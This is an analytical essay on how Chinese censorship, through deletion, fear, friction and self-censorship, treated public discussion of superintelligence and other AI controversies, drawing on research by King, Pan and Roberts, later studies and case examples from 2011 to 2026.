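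The closest parallel to a scare about AI is a rumour about salt that spread in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011. People heard that the iodine in salt would protect them from radiation, and they rushed to buy it. The rumour was false and had nothing to do with the state, but censors deleted many posts about it. Censors can therefore target a frightening claim about technology if it makes crowds of people act.

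*Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) describes an experiment the same researchers ran in 2013 to test their theory. They opened accounts on 100 sites, including Weibo, and submitted 1,200 posts they had written themselves. They assigned the posts to accounts at random, so differences between the accounts could not explain the results. Posts about events with collective action potential were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other events. Whether a post supported or attacked the government again made no clear difference, even when it named leaders.

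### Where criticism was riskier

Later research found less room for criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that many posts in the 2011 data coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked for public comment on its proposals. Officials had therefore invited some of the criticism that censors left alone. They concluded that the original claim should be stated more cautiously.

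WeChat also seems to have been stricter than the blogs and forums of 2011. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) found that many deleted WeChat posts were about government policy and news, especially corruption, although its sample was not random. *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain* (Ji and Bowersox, 2022) described an experiment on information shared in smaller circles, which suggested that censors treated criticism of the government as harshly as calls for collective action. Much of the discussion of AI took place on WeChat, so people writing about it there had more reason to avoid criticising officials than the 2013 study implies.

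Tai and Fu (2020), in *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point*, compared 2,280 censored WeChat articles with similar articles that had survived, and found that more specific articles were more likely to be censored. In a separate group of articles about international trade, censors even removed some pro-government articles when they revealed conflicts.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Deletion is only one form of censorship. Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the 2013 study, describes three forms in her book *Censored* (2018).

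Censorship through fear relies on people knowing the rules and expecting punishment for breaking them. It works badly on the general public, because a visible ban makes people curious or angry. Roberts compared Weibo users who had written similar posts, only one of which censors had removed. Users whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the subject. She says in an interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that the government therefore directs fear mainly at journalists, opinion leaders and other influential people.

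Friction makes information harder to reach without forbidding it. For example, a search engine can move a page far down its results, or a blocked website may require special software to open. Most people are busy and soon give up. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people overlook the subject. In Farrell's *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts explained that people often don't notice either method, which makes both less likely to backfire.

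Jiang Xiaoyuan and Zhao Tingyang, the best-known people warning about superintelligence, were both still in print years after their first warnings, though someone might have told them privately to avoid certain points. If officials had wanted to stop the discussion through fear, they would probably have silenced these two first.

Friction almost certainly affected the discussion, even if no one objected to its subject. *Censored* describes a 2015 survey of urban residents in which only 5% had ever got around the Great Firewall. Most of the others cited inconvenience, lack of knowledge or lack of need rather than fear. A Chinese reader who finished Urban's essay and wanted more could not easily watch a lecture on YouTube or follow the argument on Twitter. Readers depended on what translators and publishers chose to provide, which helps explain why a few texts had so much influence.

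It is less clear whether there was flooding, Roberts's term for coordinated efforts to draw attention away from something. The many cheerful articles about AI would have made warnings harder to find, but they may have been ordinary promotion by officials and companies.

### Why extinction was a fairly safe subject

Roberts and her colleagues contrasted their theory with an older theory that censors remove whatever criticises the state. The two theories predict different outcomes for many posts, but the same outcome for a typical essay on superintelligence. The posts below are invented examples.

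| Post | If censors target collective action | If censors target criticism of the state |
|---|---|---|
| An essay arguing that superintelligence could end humanity | Leave | Leave |
| A call to protest outside an AI company | Remove | Leave |
| A rumour that an AI will cut off a city's power, as people rush to buy candles | Remove | Leave |
| An attack on police use of facial recognition | Leave | Remove |

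Under both theories, censors would leave the essay alone, so its survival would not show that officials took the idea seriously or even knew about it. Neither Urban's story of Turry nor Hawking's speech in Beijing named a Chinese official or called for a street gathering. Hawking did ask his audience to support treaties and sign letters to governments, which came closer to organising people, but he was speaking at an industry conference about dangers to the whole world.

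Warnings about superintelligence were also usually vague. They gave no firm date, accused no particular Chinese company and involved no victims whose relatives could demand compensation. Tai and Fu's finding suggests that this vagueness made them less likely to be censored.

*Dilemma of Criticism* quotes a rival view from an earlier study, that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Under this view, too, censors would leave most essays on superintelligence alone. An author could get into trouble by asking whether the Party could be trusted with such a machine, or whether a machine might govern better. But in 2018 the Global Times website reposted an article that raised the possibility of a conscious AI governing in place of humans.

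Officials could also have had an economic reason to suppress warnings, since they were promoting the industry. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) suggests that they may be silencing AI pessimists, and reports that censors have deleted posts about self-driving vehicle crashes. A crash is a specific event with victims and a manufacturer, so this example is weak evidence of how censors treat speculation. If censors had removed anything that might make AI look bad, the alarming texts that academics and Wenhui Bao published after July 2017 would have been obvious targets.

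The theory of collective action also implies that talk of extinction was safe partly because it did not lead to organised action. The authorities would have reacted very differently to a group that organised marches to demand a ban on superintelligence, even if it had praised the Party.

### AI stories that were closer to politics

Several other AI stories from these years had a Chinese target. They show more clearly where the limits lay.

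| Case | Target of the criticism | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Two chatbots on Tencent's QQ, 2017 | The Party and China | Tencent withdrew both |
| Megvii's classroom monitoring | A company and schools | The education ministry said it intended to regulate AI in schools |
| Food delivery algorithms, 2020 | Two large companies | The companies promised changes |
| Face scans at a Hangzhou wildlife park, 2019–2021 | A business | A customer won part of his lawsuit |
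| Health codes in Henan province, 2022 | City officials | The city punished five of them |

In the summer of 2017, Tencent took two chatbots offline after users of its messaging service QQ shared screenshots of their conversations with them. BabyQ had answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and Microsoft's XiaoBing had said that its Chinese dream was to go to America. Tencent said that outside companies had supplied both chatbots. It is not publicly known whether an official told Tencent to remove them.

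This was a small loss of control over AI, because the chatbots said things no Chinese company would have wanted them to say. It fits Sheehan's point that "controllable" AI in China long meant control over politics and security. Tencent could switch the chatbots off at once, so nobody had reason to connect them with Turry. But companies now had a practical reason to worry about machines whose answers they could not predict.

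Journalists had a lot of freedom to attack companies. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* describes 23 influential investigations from 2019 to 2023, all of which appeared on WeChat, as generally sceptical of AI, if not hostile to it. One, in Vista View magazine, described how matchmaking apps trained people to click on the "right" profiles instead of following their own feelings. Others explained how apps recorded users' behaviour and fed it into addictive algorithms that even the engineers barely understood.

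The best-known investigation, People Magazine's September 2020 report on delivery riders, began as an inquiry into their high accident rate. The reporter discovered the algorithms' role along the way. After the article went viral, two major companies pledged to adjust their apps and improve working conditions. In July 2021, seven government bodies told delivery companies not to use the "strictest algorithm" to judge riders. Media pressure later also helped curb facial recognition at hotel check-ins.

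By King and colleagues' account, riders might have been a risky subject, since angry workers can strike. The article's focus on the companies probably helped, as did its timing, because the government began a campaign against the power of internet companies soon afterwards. Sixth Tone notes that investigations are more likely to lead to change when they match what regulators already want. Gueorguiev and Malesky's point about invited criticism may also apply here, in which case officials may have welcomed the article rather than just tolerated it.

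Facial recognition was a safe subject if a business was using it. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou in 2019 after it required members to scan their faces. The Chinese press followed the case closely, and a court ordered the park to delete his facial data. In March 2021 the state broadcaster's annual consumer programme exposed shops that secretly scanned customers' faces. Police use was riskier to discuss, and even academics who wrote about AI ethics seldom mentioned it.

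The health codes are the hardest case to classify. During the pandemic, people had to show a green code on their phones to travel or enter buildings, and a red one meant quarantine. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, many of whom had planned to protest there because they could not withdraw their savings. The subject was sensitive because it involved a protest and criticism of officials, yet Chinese media reported it, many Weibo users condemned it, and Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, said that health codes should serve only to control the epidemic. The leadership could blame city officials for misusing a national system, but arguing that the system itself gave the state too much power would have been much riskier.

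### Why silence proves little

Many texts that warned about superintelligence are still available. This is good evidence that censors tolerated them, especially the books, which several editors had to approve. It is much weaker evidence that censors tolerated every text on the subject.

Some censorship happens before anyone can read a post. In a 2013 experiment by King and colleagues, sites held 40% of submissions for review, and 63% of those never appeared, which is about a quarter of all submissions. A researcher who looked only for pages that had disappeared would have missed the blocked posts. The share would probably be lower for essays about AI, because the experiment used posts about protests and controversial policies.

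The same experiment showed that automatic filters were crude. They searched for words that appeared just as often in posts praising the government, and sometimes held those posts back more than critical ones. An essay on AI could therefore disappear because of a word that had little to do with its argument. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) describes a WeChat user who joked about Xi Jinping and "immortality" in 2025, after microphones had picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing long life. The message stayed on the sender's computer but vanished from his phone, and his colleague never received it. Immortality was also one of the two futures in Urban's essay. If a filter had blocked someone from sharing the essay because of that word, the sender could easily have thought the reason was superintelligence, or not noticed the block at all.

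Written censorship orders sometimes leak, as the notice against live coverage of Ke Jie's match did in 2017, so the lack of a known order about extreme risk is some evidence that officials issued few or none. Suppose each order has a 10% chance of becoming public. If officials had issued 30 orders against discussing extreme risk, the chance that all stayed secret would be only about 4% (0.9 to the power of 30). If they had issued five, it would be 59%. The 10% is invented, and orders sent to the same offices may leak together, but the lack of leaks is much stronger evidence against a long campaign than against a few quiet instructions.

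Self-censorship is even harder to detect, because the text is never written. King and colleagues acknowledged that their method misses it, along with the threats and arrests that encourage it. People in the industry told them that the exact rules were uncertain, and they suggested that vague rules may make people more cautious than clear ones. A scholar who wanted to write about superintelligence and the Party might have left out the Party or chosen another subject. A novelist with a story like *China 2185*, in which Mao comes back to life, could expect trouble however the story treated minds beyond human control.

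Nobody appears to have searched systematically for censorship of this subject. A researcher could start by searching collections of leaked orders and archives of deleted posts, such as Weiboscope, which Roberts used, for "superintelligence", "loss of control" and "AI threat theory". Finding nothing would be more informative if the same search turned up deletions about other AI stories, since that would show that the archive could record deletions of this kind. Interviews with editors could reveal articles they had turned down.

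### What editors left out in 2025 and 2026

Later coverage gives a better idea of what Chinese editors thought was sensitive, because it can be compared with the originals. AI Frontiers collected Chinese coverage of four Western essays. All four predict superintelligence within a few years, and rivalry between the United States and China is central to each. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* also treats the Communist Party as a grave threat.

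Of the 61 Chinese sources, 85% took no position on the essays they described. Only 43% mentioned the rivalry between the US and China, usually in passing. Of the sources on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the two countries race to build superintelligence, 60% mentioned it, compared with 18% of those on Amodei's essay. This may be because the plot of *AI 2027* is hard to retell without the race, though one popular WeChat account published a shortened timeline that didn't mention China.

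AI Frontiers estimates that coverage of two warnings about AI, *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, reached more than a million readers each, and Zhihu discussions of them had nearly 200,000 and 280,000 views, respectively. The Paper, a state-owned news site, covered both. All four original essays also appeared to be accessible in mainland China without special software, although relatively few people there would read a long essay in English.

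The study attributes the omissions mainly to writers and editors rather than to state orders, since the originals were available and some Chinese sources discussed China openly. It cites an earlier analysis of coverage of *AI 2027* that also suggested self-censorship. Some editors may instead have thought that their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. That would explain why they left out the rivalry, but not why one translation of Amodei's essay avoided naming the Party.

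These articles appeared after the leadership had begun to speak about the risks of AI, so we cannot infer from them what an editor would have dared to print in 2016. But King, Pan and Roberts's work suggests the same pattern for the earlier years, in which editors could allow discussion of the danger from machines as long as they kept the Party out of it. Editors before 2023 also had less to remove. Hawking's Beijing speech, for example, did not mention the Party or a race with China.
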